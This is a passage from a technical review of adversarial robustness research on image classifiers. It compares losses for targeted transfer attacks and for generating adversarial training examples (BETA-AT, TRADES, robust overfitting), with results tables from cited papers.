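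They also describe MALT as five times faster than AutoAttack, with 1,900 forward and backward passes per image instead of 9,727. The new ranking adds 100 backward passes to the 1,800 passes that targeted Auto-PGD needs anyway, so the speedup comes from leaving out AutoAttack's other components, one of which uses 5,000 forward passes by itself. AutoAttack includes those components for models whose gradients mislead Auto-PGD, so MALT is a better replacement for the targeted part of AutoAttack than for the whole set.

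The ranking relies on gradients at the clean image remaining informative near the boundary. This is the same near-linearity that favours MultiTargeted. Melamed and colleagues prove a version of this for two-layer networks whose training data lie in a low-dimensional subspace. Their theorem doesn't cover the deep networks in their experiments, so the evidence for those is empirical.

Committing to a single target is a much weaker strategy than trying several. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) tested the single-target strategy on two adversarially trained ImageNet networks, using SimBA and Square Attack, which rely only on the model's outputs. SimBA succeeded on 22–28% of the images and Square Attack on 56–70%, with no statistically significant difference between untargeted runs and runs that fixed a target. On the larger network, attacks on nearly all images either succeeded within 100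 iterations or never succeeded, so a better choice of direction could have affected few of them. The test used only 50 images, so it could have missed a difference of several percentage points.

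## Choosing a loss for attacks that must transfer to another model

An attacker who can't compute gradients on a model, here called the test model, can still craft an adversarial example on a source model whose weights they have, then try it on the test model. The example transfers if the test model makes the intended mistake.

Targeted examples transfer far less often than untargeted ones. In *Logit Margin Matters*, Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) crafted both kinds on ResNet-50, using 20 steps with the cross-entropy loss. Three other ImageNet networks, DenseNet-121, VGG-16 and Inception-v3, misclassified 85.2%, 82.7% and 51.3% of the untargeted examples. The same networks assigned the target class to only 27.0%, 17.4% and 2.3% of the targeted ones, even though the targeted attack used extra techniques to improve transfer.

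An untargeted example succeeds if the network predicts any of the 999 wrong classes, but a targeted one transfers only if the perturbation pushes both networks toward the same class. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, started from random noise and set no limit on the size of targeted perturbations. The resulting images showed recognizable features of the target class. They infer that targeted transfer depends on meaningful features that different networks share, while untargeted transfer does not require them.

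Almost all the experiments below use an L-infinity budget of 16/255, twice the usual CIFAR-10 budget, and the same 1,000 ImageNet-style images, each with an assigned target class.

### Why crossing the source model's boundary is not enough

Two networks trained on the same data have different decision boundaries. Suppose the target class's lead over the highest-scoring other class is always 5 logits smaller on the test model than on the source model. An attack that stops at a lead of 1 on the source model then fails on the test model, while one that continues to a lead of 10 succeeds.

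*Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026), a paper on generating adversarial images, defines the margin γ* as p_t minus the largest other probability on an ideal classifier. It assumes that test models differ from this ideal by a bounded amount on average. If the resulting difference in margin is at most B on average, Markov's inequality implies that transfer to a random test model fails with probability at most B/γ*. With B = 0.2, a margin of 0.4 guarantees success at least half the time, and a margin of 0.8 at least three quarters of the time. But the attacker can measure the margin only on the source model, and may raise it there by exploiting quirks that other networks don't share.

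Targeted cross-entropy stops increasing the target logit's lead over competing logits once the target's probability, p_t, nears 1. Weng and colleagues tracked the logits of 50 examples on ResNet-50 over 300 steps. The lead rose quickly and then levelled off at around 10. After that, the target logit and the competing logits fell together.

The usual explanation, a vanishing gradient, is incomplete because these attacks take sign steps, which discard the gradient's size. The gradient does shrink. When the target logit leads a single rival by 10, its weight in the gradient is only about 0.00005. This matters if the attack uses momentum and takes the sign of a running sum of gradients. For example, if ten early gradients at one pixel add up to 10 and each later gradient is −0.0025, reversing the sign of the sum would take 4,000 steps. The standard momentum method prevents this by dividing each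 gradient by its L1 norm before adding it to the sum.

The gradient's direction also matters. When the target is far ahead, cross-entropy pushes the strongest rival's logit down about as hard as it pushes the target's logit up. The strongest rival on the test model may be a different class, in which case much of this optimization is wasted.

### The Poincaré and triplet losses

In *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2020) were among the first to attribute poor targeted transfer to cross-entropy. They found that successive perturbations became very similar late in the attack, even with normalized gradients, and called this "noise curing". To fix this, they proposed a loss whose gradient should grow as the attack approaches its target.

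They divide the logit vector by the sum of its absolute values to get u. The vector v has 0.9999 in the target's position and zeros elsewhere. The loss is the Poincaré distance between them, a measure from hyperbolic geometry:

L_Po = arccosh(1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)))

This distance grows steeply near the surface of the unit ball, where v lies. If u points straight at v and has length r, the gradient with respect to u has size 2/(1 − r²), which is 2 at the centre of the ball and about 10.5 at r = 0.9.

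On ImageNet, however, u probably stays near the centre. If the target's logit is 20 and the other 999 logits have an average size of 1, the target's share of the total is only 2%. The gradient there is almost the same as at the centre, and the loss is less than 1% lower. Zhao and colleagues likewise measured a nearly flat loss throughout the attack. In that region, the loss falls mainly when the target's share grows, and raising all the logits in proportion doesn't change the share. Weng and colleagues found that the target's lead levelled off under this loss too, slightly later than under cross-entropy.

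Li and colleagues add a triplet loss to move the image away from its true class. It compares the angles between the logit vector and the two labels, and for labels with a single 1 it simplifies to

L_trip = max((|z_y| − |z_t|)/‖z‖₂ + 0.007, 0)

The full loss is L_Po + 0.01 · L_trip. L_trip is a margin between the true and target logits, divided by the norm of the logit vector. Its gradient vanishes soon after the target logit exceeds the true one.

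They tested the losses on six normally trained Inception and ResNet networks, crafting examples on five in 20 steps and testing them on the sixth. When the attack randomly resized and padded the image at each step, average success rose from 29.1% with cross-entropy to 35.9% with the Poincaré distance and 38.0% with both terms. When it instead smoothed the gradient to imitate small shifts of the image, success rose from 30.6% to 38.3% and 39.4%, so most of the gain in both cases came from the Poincaré distance.

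### The logit loss

Zhao and colleagues use a much simpler loss, the target's logit with its sign reversed:

L = −z_t

The logit loss, which is the negative of the target logit, has a gradient of −1 for the target logit and 0 for all others. This gradient therefore doesn't shrink as the attack progresses, and it doesn't directly lower the logit of any competing class. The attacks combined each loss with momentum, gradient smoothing and random resizing, and ran for up to 300 steps of size 2/255. The table shows success rates for examples crafted on ResNet-50 and tested on DenseNet-121.

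| Steps | Cross-entropy | Poincaré and triplet | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 26.9% | 26.7% | 29.3% |
| 100 | 39.4% | 53.0% | 63.3% |
| 300 | 42.6% | 54.7% | 72.5% |

Changing the loss from cross-entropy to the logit gains only 2.4 points at 20 steps, but 30 points at 300 steps. Earlier work had mostly stopped at 20 steps or fewer, which is enough for untargeted attacks but too few to show most of the difference between targeted losses. Running cross-entropy for longer doesn't close the gap here, since its result after 300 steps is still far below the logit loss's after 100.

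Zhao and colleagues also tested the Carlini–Wagner margin, both with several values of κ and without the limit that κ imposes. The margin at first did even worse than cross-entropy, and the logit loss transferred much better than the margin in every case. This is the best evidence that a constant gradient is not enough, because the unlimited margin's weights never shrink either. They suggest that suppressing other classes makes it harder to raise the target's logit.

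Which loss works better depends on the target class. When the target was the class ranked second on the clean image, cross-entropy succeeded 89.9% of the time and the logit loss 83.8%. For the lowest-ranked class, the figures were 25.1% and 52.8%, respectively. Testing only on easy targets would therefore lead to choosing the wrong loss for hard ones.

Zhao and colleagues tested the losses on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-recognition service, using adversarial examples crafted for 100 images on four source networks together. They counted a success if the target, or a class with a similar meaning, appeared anywhere in the list of labels returned with at least 50% confidence. The logit loss succeeded on 18 images, cross-entropy on 7 and Li and colleagues' loss on 8. Cross-entropy and the logit loss each removed the true label from the list for 51 images, so switching from cross-entropy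 to the logit loss improved only the targeted result.

### Cross-entropy on rescaled logits

Weng and colleagues kept cross-entropy but reduced the logits before computing it, so that a larger lead is necessary before the loss saturates. Their simplest version divides every logit by a temperature T. The gradient becomes

∇L = (1/T) · Σ_i p̂_i · (∇z_i − ∇z_t)

where p̂_i is the probability after the division. Suppose the target's logit is 20 and its two rivals have logits of 10 and 5. Ordinary cross-entropy gives the target a weight of −0.00005 and puts more than 99% of the opposing weight on the first rival. With T = 5, the weights are about −0.16, 0.11 and 0.04 before the factor 1/T, so the gradient is about 700 times larger overall and the second rival also counts.

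Dividing the logits by a very large temperature T gives all 1,000 ImageNet classes nearly equal probabilities. The cross-entropy gradient is then close to the gradient of the average logit minus the target logit, divided by T. Weng and colleagues argue that the average contributes almost nothing because the classifier's weight vectors nearly cancel. This leaves the gradient of the logit loss scaled by 1/T, and the scaling doesn't affect a sign step. Their results support this argument, with transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 at 72.3% for T = 100 and 71.8% for the logit loss. Raising T therefore moves the loss from ordinary cross-entropy, which concentrates on the strongest rival class, towards the logit loss, which ignores rivals.

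A second version replaces T with the current gap between the two largest logits. This is the MIFPE rescaling applied to a target class, and it keeps the gradient from vanishing once the target class has the largest logit. Despite the name "margin-based calibration", the loss is still cross-entropy, not a difference of two logits.

The third version maximizes the cosine of the angle between the network's final features φ and the target's weight vector W_t:

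L = −(W_t · φ) / (‖W_t‖ ‖φ‖)

The table gives Weng and colleagues' success rates after 300 steps, averaged over five runs.

| Loss | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 | VGG-16 to ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 42.7% | 29.1% | 4.6% | 0.6% |
| Poincaré and triplet | 54.8% | 34.7% | 7.8% | 0.7% |
| Logit | 71.8% | 62.4% | 10.9% | 11.6% |
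| Cross-entropy, T = 5 | 77.8% | 66.1% | 12.2% | 6.9% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 10 | 77.0% | 66.4% | 11.6% | 9.7% |
| Cross-entropy, rescaled by the gap | 76.5% | 65.7% | 12.2% | 12.0% |
| Angle | 77.2% | 65.2% | 11.1% | 0.5% |

Replacing ordinary cross-entropy matters much more than choosing among its replacements. In transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the logit loss gained 29 points over cross-entropy, and the best temperature T added another 6. The best T was 5 with ResNet-50 as the source but about 50 with VGG-16, where T = 5 did worse than the logit loss. The angle loss failed completely on VGG-16. Rescaling by the gap worked on every source without tuning, but it was weak on difficult targets. When the target was the class ranked last on the clean image, it succeeded 23.0% of the time, compared with 52.4% for the logit loss and 62.5% for T = 10.

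In that test of target rank, Weng and colleagues' cross-entropy baseline may be too low. Their figures for the logit loss are within two points of Zhao and colleagues', but their figures for cross-entropy are 12 to 23 points lower. The comparison between the logit loss and the rescaled losses doesn't depend on this baseline.

Having to choose a calibration for each source model is a practical weakness, because the attacker can't test the result on the real target. *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024), a follow-up by the same group, proposes a normalization meant to remove this choice and reports higher success than with the logit loss.

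### Source models and input transformations

The choice of loss can make little difference when an attack uses several source models. Zhao and colleagues repeated the test with five source networks and a test model of similar design, this time using all three transfer techniques. After 20 steps, average success was 51.6% for cross-entropy, 56.8% for Li and colleagues' loss and 57.8% for the logit loss. After 100 steps, the figures were 87.7%, 84.4% and 88.1%, so cross-entropy nearly matched the logit loss and slightly outperformed Li and colleagues' loss, which uses the Poincaré distance. When no source network resembled the test model, the logit loss again did much better than cross-entropy.

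Comparison with Li and colleagues' results also shows how much the rest of the attack contributes. In nearly the same test, cross-entropy reached about 30% after 20 steps in their experiments and 51.6% after 20 steps in Zhao and colleagues'. Li and colleagues combined fewer transfer techniques and used smaller steps. The 20-point difference is more than twice what Li and colleagues gained by changing the loss.

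Random resizing matters most of the three techniques. Zhao and colleagues found that it produced substantial targeted transfer on its own, while momentum or gradient smoothing alone made little difference. The random changes keep the attack from relying on details of the source network that disappear when the image moves or changes size.

Stronger transformations help even more. Object-based diverse input (ODI) pastes the image onto a random 3D object, such as a pillow or a book, and renders it with varying light and viewpoint before each gradient computation. With ODI and the logit loss, Weng and colleagues report 67.4% success from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3, compared with 10.9% in their earlier test with random resizing. Replacing the logit loss with cross-entropy rescaled by the gap raised ODI's average over nine test models from 53.4% to 57.2%. They didn't test ODI with ordinary cross-entropy,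 so it is unknown how much that loss would reduce success under strong transformations.

A loss without an upper limit can also interfere with other parts of the attack. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) adds a term that makes the features of a random crop resemble those of the whole image. The term helped less than expected with the logit loss, probably because the target's logit can grow indefinitely and eventually outweigh the added term, whose cosine similarity can't exceed 1.

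The loss also matters when the attacker trains a network to generate perturbations for one target class. Weng and colleagues trained such generators for ten classes against ResNet-50. Their average success rate on four other convolutional networks was 76% with ordinary cross-entropy, 90% with T = 5 and 94% with the angle loss. TTP, an earlier method that matches the perturbed images to real images of the target class, reached 80%. These generators need many training images, whereas the other attacks optimize each image separately.

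Changing the source network can also help. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer et al., 2021) reports that training the source to resist very small perturbations substantially improved targeted transfer, even between convolutional networks and transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. An ordinary transformer is a much poorer source. Weng and colleagues tried four losses on the transformer ViT-B/16, and all reached 100% targeted success on it, but at most 1.7% of the examples transferred to the similar DeiT-B after 20 steps. More steps made the examples overfit the source. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) reports similarly low transfer for attacks that use image generators. The strongest succeeded on 85.5% of images against its ViT-B source but on at most 1.41% against any other network.

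### Recent results and adversarially trained test models

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compares many published attacks under common settings, with ResNet-50 as the source model and 300 steps for targeted attacks. Among the input transformations, L2T had the highest average targeted success rate. It learns which transformations to apply during the attack. The paper tested it on seven unseen networks without defences, three convolutional and four built wholly or partly on transformers. Its success rate ranged from 41.5% to 93.6%, with a mean of about 78%. Everywhere Attack, the best method designed specifically for targeted attacks, averaged 54% on the same networks.

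Wang and colleagues don't combine methods from different categories, so their benchmark can't show whether a better loss would improve L2T. One result suggests that implementation details such as the loss still matter. ODI reached 28.9% on Inception-v3 and 21.3% on VGG-16, far below the 67.4% and 76.8% that Weng and colleagues obtained with the logit loss. Both studies used ResNet-50, the same budget and 300 steps. If Wang and colleagues ran ODI with ordinary cross-entropy, the loss could explain much of the gap, but the set-ups also differ in image size and gradient smoothing.

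Targeted transfer to adversarially trained networks remains rare. L2T and Everywhere Attack each succeeded on only 0.2% of images against the benchmark's adversarially trained model. Wang and colleagues list 45.2% for another attack, OPS, but that is probably an untargeted success rate. It is close to the benchmark's untargeted results on that model, and every other attack in the same comparison scored 0.2% or less.

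Success rates were higher in tests that were easier for the attacker. Li and colleagues attacked three networks whose training had included adversarial examples crafted on other models, and the source ensemble for each attack contained the other two networks. With random resizing, success was about 1% for every loss. Gradient smoothing made more difference than the choice of loss. It raised success to between 6.1% and 13.7% with cross-entropy, and adding the Poincaré and triplet losses raised it further, to between 8.4% and 18.1%.

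Weng and colleagues found a larger relative effect on a ResNet-50 trained to resist L2 perturbations. Attacks reached their target on 3.5% of images with cross-entropy, 11.0% with the logit loss and 13.4% with cross-entropy at T = 5. But a perturbation that changes every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by 16/255 has an L2 norm of about 24, far above the usual L2 budgets for training such networks. The same group also used ODI to attack two adversarially trained Inception-type networks, and success stayed below 2% with the logit loss and both rescaled losses.

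## Choosing the loss that generates the training examples

An attack that finds more adversarial examples at test time might also supply better examples to train on. In adversarial training, the attacker normally raises the cross-entropy and the trainer lowers it. The attacker could instead raise a logit margin, while the trainer still lowers the cross-entropy on the resulting images. Two research groups have tried this, and their results seem to conflict.

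### The case for two different losses

Robey and colleagues argue that the attacker and the defender should optimize different losses, because an upper bound on the error, such as cross-entropy, works for the defender but can mislead the attacker.

They illustrate this with two outputs that an attacker might be able to produce from the same image. The table shows their example for ten classes, with the logit margins added.

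| Output | True class | Strongest wrong class | Cross-entropy | Logit margin | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.11 | 0.10 | 2.21 | −0.10 | correct |
| B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.04 | wrong |

In output A, the classifier spreads its probability almost evenly over all ten classes, but the true class is still narrowly on top. In output B, the true class has a higher probability than in A, but another class outranks it, so the input is an adversarial example. Maximizing cross-entropy leads an attacker to choose A and miss the adversarial example at B, which maximizing the margin would find.

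The example gives only probabilities, so it doesn't show that a real network would produce both outputs within one perturbation budget. The two-input linear classifier described earlier shows that a similar failure can happen.

Game theorists call a contest zero-sum if one player gains exactly what the other loses. Ordinary adversarial training has this form because both players use the same loss. Robey and colleagues replace it with a non-zero-sum problem:

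minimize over θ: the average over (x, y) of L(θ, x + δ*, y)

where δ* maximizes the largest z_j − z_y over all wrong classes j and all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

In this problem, maximizing the margin is as exact for the attacker as counting errors, because the largest margin is positive exactly when the classifier errs. The defender still minimizes cross-entropy. By contrast, Robey and colleagues conclude that the usual formulation "voids all guarantees on the robustness of trained classifiers".

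### What an exact search would guarantee

That conclusion is too strong. The derivation below uses only the definition of cross-entropy and does not come from any of the papers discussed here.

Cross-entropy is never negative and, as noted earlier, reaches at least log 2 (about 0.69 with natural logarithms) whenever the classifier errs. Every vulnerable image therefore has a maximum cross-entropy of at least log 2 within the budget. It follows that

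share of vulnerable images ≤ (average maximum cross-entropy) / log 2

If an exact inner maximization gives an average loss of 0.20 on the training set, at most 29% of the training images are vulnerable. If the average loss is above 0.69, the bound exceeds 100% and is uninformative.

In the example, an exact attacker would first choose output A, and the trainer would reduce the cross-entropy at A. But as long as the attacker can still reach B, the worst-case loss can't fall below 0.71. To bring it below log 2, the trainer must remove the adversarial example.

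The margin attacker's perturbation also yields a valid bound. On a vulnerable image, an exact margin search finds an error, so the cross-entropy there is at least log 2. It also can't exceed the maximum cross-entropy. For each image, then,

log 2 (if vulnerable) or 0 (if not) ≤ cross-entropy at the largest margin ≤ largest cross-entropy

The non-zero-sum objective therefore has a tighter bound. In the example it gives 0.71 instead of 2.21.

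The number of classes determines how much the two searches can differ. With ten classes, a correctly classified image gives the true class a probability of at least 1/10, so its cross-entropy is at most log 10, or 2.30. If an exact search finds a maximum cross-entropy below log 2, or 0.69, no adversarial example exists. If the maximum is above 2.30, the returned perturbation is adversarial. If it is between these values, the image may be vulnerable even though the returned perturbation is not adversarial. With 1,000 classes, the upper limit rises to 6.91. With two classes, both limits are log 2, and the margin and cross-entropy have the same maximizer. Because the upper limit depends on the number of classes, the statement by Robey and colleagues that cross-entropy can grow arbitrarily large without an error holds only if the number of classes grows too.

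Published results also show that some guarantees remain. *Provable Robustness of Adversarial Training for Learning Halfspaces with Noise* (2021) proves guarantees for adversarial training of linear classifiers with convex losses, including cross-entropy. For linear classifiers, the trainer can solve the inner maximization exactly. For deep networks, *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) replaces the inner search with a computable upper bound on the worst-case loss, and a low bound guarantees robustness.

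Ordinary PGD training has no such guarantee because PGD may reach a cross-entropy well below the true maximum, so a low average loss doesn't limit the share of vulnerable images. A margin loss has the same problem, since PGD can also stop short of its maximum. As discussed earlier, adversarial training with cross-entropy also lacks the stronger property of consistency. *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* (2023) proves related bounds for cross-entropy without an attacker and proposes a separate family of smooth losses for adversarial robustness.

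Using two losses also has a theoretical cost. As the weights θ change, the best perturbation δ* changes too, so the full gradient of the training loss has two parts:

dL/dθ = ∂L/∂θ + (∂L/∂δ) · (dδ*/dθ)

Part of the training gradient comes from δ* changing with the model's weights. Under Danskin's theorem, the trainer can ignore this part if δ* maximizes the same loss L that the trainer minimizes, because a small shift in δ* then has no first-order effect on L. If δ* maximizes the margin while the trainer minimizes cross-entropy, a small shift can raise or lower the cross-entropy, so this part may not vanish. Robey and colleagues' training algorithm uses the margin to choose δ* but still ignores this part of the gradient.

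Algorithms for bilevel optimization, where one problem includes the solution of another, try to account for this dependence. *A Doubly Stochastically Perturbed Algorithm for Linearly Constrained Bilevel Optimization* (2025) reports that three such algorithms generally did better than adversarial training and TRADES with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The comparison is between optimization methods and doesn't test a margin as the inner loss.

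### Training with the best targeted attack

BETA-AT is adversarial training with BETA, Robey and colleagues' attack on every wrong class, as the inner search. One update for a CIFAR-10 image works as follows:

1. Run BETA for T steps against all nine wrong classes, starting each perturbation at a random point within the budget.
2. Keep the perturbation with the largest final margin and discard the other eight.
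3. Compute the cross-entropy of the true class on the image with that perturbation.
4. Update the weights to reduce this cross-entropy.

With T = 10, the attack needs 90 gradient computations per image, compared with 10 for ordinary PGD training.

Robey and colleagues also describe a smooth version that keeps all nine perturbations. It weights each perturbation's cross-entropy by a softmax of the margins, so perturbations with similar margins have similar influence on the update. They give no experimental results for this version.

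They tested BETA-AT by training ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255. They compared it with PGD training, TRADES and MART, a method that treats misclassified and correctly classified training images differently. For each method, they report the checkpoint that did best on validation images and the last checkpoint. The table gives the lowest accuracy across five attacks: the fast gradient sign method, PGD with 10 steps, PGD with 40 steps, BETA with 10 steps, and Auto-PGD.

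| Training method | Attack gradients per image | Clean, best checkpoint | Lowest robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Lowest robust accuracy, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 10 | 83.71% | 43.64% | 39.45% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 10 | 81.64% | 43.34% | 40.97% |
| MART, 10 steps | 10 | 78.80% | 44.81% | 41.12% |
| BETA-AT, 5 steps | 45 | 87.02% | 41.44% | 41.02% |
| BETA-AT, 10 steps | 90 | 85.37% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
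| BETA-AT, 20 steps | 180 | 82.11% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

The fairest comparison uses each model's lowest score, because each attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy and the attack that gives the tightest bound varies by model. At its last checkpoint, the PGD-trained network scored 39.45% against 40-step PGD but 42.62% against Auto-PGD, which is normally the stronger attack. Auto-PGD gave the lowest score for every BETA-AT network. At the last checkpoint, ten-step BETA-AT beats PGD training by 5.6 points under 40-step PGD, 1.5 points under Auto-PGD, and 4.7 points by their lowest scores.

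At the best checkpoint, most of that advantage disappears. Ten-step BETA-AT was 0.7 points more robust than PGD training and 0.5 points less robust than MART, and it used nine times as many attack gradients as either. The 20-step version had the highest robust accuracy but used 18 times as many gradients as its competitors. Going from 5 to 20 steps also lowered clean accuracy by almost five points, so some of the gain in robustness reflects a trade-off between the two. Ten-step BETA-AT still had 1.7 points higher clean accuracy than PGD training.

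The baselines may also be weak. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, trained a PreActResNet-18, a close relative of ResNet-18, with ordinary ten-step PGD and the same budget. Their best checkpoint scored 47.51% against AutoAttack, higher than any score in the table above, even though AutoAttack is more demanding than the attacks used there. Their TRADES network scored 46.40% at its last checkpoint, also higher than 20-step BETA-AT. The two groups' training settings differ, so the comparison can't rank the methods, but it suggests that better-tuned baselines would narrow or remove BETA-AT's advantage.

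### Robust overfitting

BETA-AT's clearest benefit is that robust accuracy hardly falls between the best checkpoint and the last. With PGD training, the lowest score falls by 4.2 points. This decline is called robust overfitting. After a certain point, further training keeps improving robustness on the training images but reduces it on test images.

*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) measured the effect on several datasets. The table shows the paper's error rates as accuracies. The best figure is the highest robust test accuracy reached during training, and the final figure is the average over the last five epochs (passes through the training data).

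| Dataset | L-infinity budget | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Overfitting had a smaller effect for L2 budgets on CIFAR-10, where robust accuracy fell from 71.6% to 68.9%. It also occurred in Rice and colleagues' reproduction of TRADES, where robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. On CIFAR-10 the decline began shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. Smoother schedules still led to overfitting, and their best robust accuracy was lower.

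The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means checking robustness on held-out images during training and keeping the best checkpoint. Rice and colleagues found that no other single remedy they tried, including weight penalties and data augmentation, clearly improved on it. With early stopping, ordinary PGD training matched the robust accuracy originally reported for TRADES. Evidence that a new inner loss improves robustness should therefore include a comparison with an early-stopped baseline.

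Robey and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to maximizing the wrong surrogate in the inner step. Wang and colleagues instead attribute it to the learning-rate cut, which they argue gives the trainer an advantage over the attacker. A smaller learning rate lets the network fit finer details, so it can memorize individual perturbed training images. Suppose the attacker adds faint dog-like patterns to a photograph of a cat. If the network memorizes the image as a cat, it may learn to associate those patterns with cats. An attacker can then use similar patterns at test time to make the network classify a dog as a cat.

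Several experiments support this account. Wang and colleagues saw no robust overfitting when they left the learning rate unchanged, but it began whenever they cut the rate, and larger cuts made it worse. They also took perturbed training images that the network misclassified at epoch 60 and tested them on networks from epoch 150 onwards. The later networks classified fewer than 25% of these images correctly without a cut, but most of them correctly after one. As the dog-and-cat example suggests, networks that mistook one class for another more often in training before the cut tended to make the reverse mistake more often on test images after it.

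Their remedy, ReBAT, keeps cross-entropy as the inner loss. It cuts the learning rate by less and penalizes differences between the network's predictions and those of a copy whose weights are a running average of the network's own. On the same PreActResNet-18, its AutoAttack accuracy was 51.13% at the best checkpoint and 51.22% at the last. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports nearly the same result for ReBAT, with 50.72% and 50.70%. Since ReBAT removes robust overfitting without changing the inner loss, cross-entropy can't be the sole cause.

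Other researchers blame robust overfitting on the labels used in the weight update. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, 2026) cites work linking it to hard labels, which assign all the probability to one class. The proposed remedy is to train on softer labels derived from the network's own predictions.

BETA-AT's results are compatible with Wang and colleagues' account, because searching nine targets makes the training attack stronger. They found that strengthening the attack after the learning-rate cut reduces overfitting, although they did this by enlarging the budget and adding steps. When they tested budgets from 0 to 20/255 throughout training, overfitting was worst at about 10/255 and milder at larger budgets.

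To separate the effect of the margin from that of a stronger search, an experimenter could give cross-entropy the same computation, for example by running PGD from nine random starts and training on the perturbation with the highest loss. Robey and colleagues didn't run this test. In the 2020 study, Gowal and colleagues found no significant improvement from more than ten PGD steps, but they stopped training early, so their result doesn't show what happens at the last checkpoint.

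### Changing only the inner loss

Gowal and colleagues compared inner losses in a more controlled way, keeping the rest of the training procedure fixed. They generated the perturbations by maximizing cross-entropy, the margin between the strongest wrong class and the true class, or a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. They paired each inner loss with two outer objectives, ordinary adversarial training and TRADES.

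TRADES starts from a division of the robust error into two parts, set out in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). The natural error counts images that the model misclassifies without any perturbation. The boundary error counts images that the model classifies correctly but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for an attack to succeed. If a model gets 15 of 100 clean images wrong and an attacker can change its answer on another 35, the robust error is 15% + 35% = 50%. TRADES uses a separate term for each part:

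L_TRADES = cross-entropy on x + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL(p(x), p(x + δ))

KL(p, q) = Σ_i p_i · log(p_i / q_i)

The first term rewards accuracy on clean images. The second, weighted by β, penalizes any difference between the model's predictions on the clean and perturbed images. For example, if a perturbation changes the probabilities from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), the divergence is 0.21. If the first class is the true one and β = 5, the loss is 0.36 + 5 × 0.21, or about 1.40. Ordinary adversarial training would use only the cross-entropy on the perturbed image, which is 0.92.

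The KL attack uses the cross-entropy gradient with the model's clean prediction in place of the true label. With p as the clean probabilities and q as the perturbed ones, the gradient with respect to the perturbed logit of class i is q_i − p_i. For an image that the model classifies correctly with high confidence, the KL and cross-entropy attacks are almost the same. At the clean image, q equals p and the KL gradient is zero, so the KL attack needs a random start.

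Gowal and colleagues compared wide residual networks (WRN-28-10), all trained on CIFAR-10 with ten-step attacks and early stopping. They trained two models per setting and kept the one with the higher robust accuracy on validation images. They tested it with 40 steps of PGD on the margin and with a stronger suite of three attacks. The suite combined Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, Auto-PGD on DLR, and their own MultiTargeted attack, which targets every wrong class. They repeated the comparison with 500,000 additional images labelled by another classifier.

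| Outer objective, inner loss | Clean | Clean, extra data | Margin PGD | Margin PGD, extra data | Suite | Suite, extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, cross-entropy | 84.85% | 90.93% | 53.87% | 61.46% | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| Ordinary, KL | 88.21% | 91.86% | 50.67% | 59.49% | 48.53% | 56.89% |
| Ordinary, margin | 85.12% | 90.01% | 54.72% | 61.53% | 48.79% | 55.18% |
| TRADES, cross-entropy | 83.01% | 89.12% | 54.19% | 61.25% | 52.76% | 58.98% |
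| TRADES, KL | 82.74% | 88.36% | 53.85% | 61.11% | 51.91% | 59.45% |
| TRADES, margin | 81.60% | 86.88% | 54.47% | 61.37% | 51.28% | 57.82% |

Ordinary adversarial training with the margin has the highest accuracy of all six under margin PGD, with and without extra data. Under the suite, its accuracy falls by 5.9 and 6.4 points, to 2.0 and 3.2 points below the same training with cross-entropy. A trainer who tested only with the loss used in training would therefore have chosen the wrong method. Chance is unlikely to explain differences this large, because results varied by only about 0.25 points when Gowal and colleagues trained the cross-entropy baseline ten times. They interpret the drop under the suite as gradient masking.

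Selecting checkpoints by their accuracy against 40-step PGD may have made the problem worse, because masking can inflate that accuracy. Training with the margin loss might have produced more robust checkpoints than the ones selected.

TRADES reduces the damage, but the margin is still the weakest inner loss under the suite in both data settings. Cross-entropy does best without extra data and KL does best with it, each by less than a point, so the comparison gives no general reason to prefer either.

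With ordinary adversarial training, the KL inner loss gave the highest clean accuracy but lower robust accuracy than cross-entropy. This is probably because the KL attack moves each image away from the model's current prediction. If that prediction is wrong, the attack may push the image towards its true class and produce an easier training example.

The comparison also shows that TRADES can outperform ordinary PGD training when both use early stopping, by 1.1 points without extra data and 1.0 with it. Rice and colleagues had found the two about equal. Without extra data, simply enlarging the perturbation budget used in training from 8/255 to 9.6/255 almost closed this gap, raising ordinary adversarial training from 50.80% to 51.81%. Averaging the model's weights during training added 1.41 points. These gains are about as large as the effect of changing the inner loss.

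### Gradient masking under TRADES

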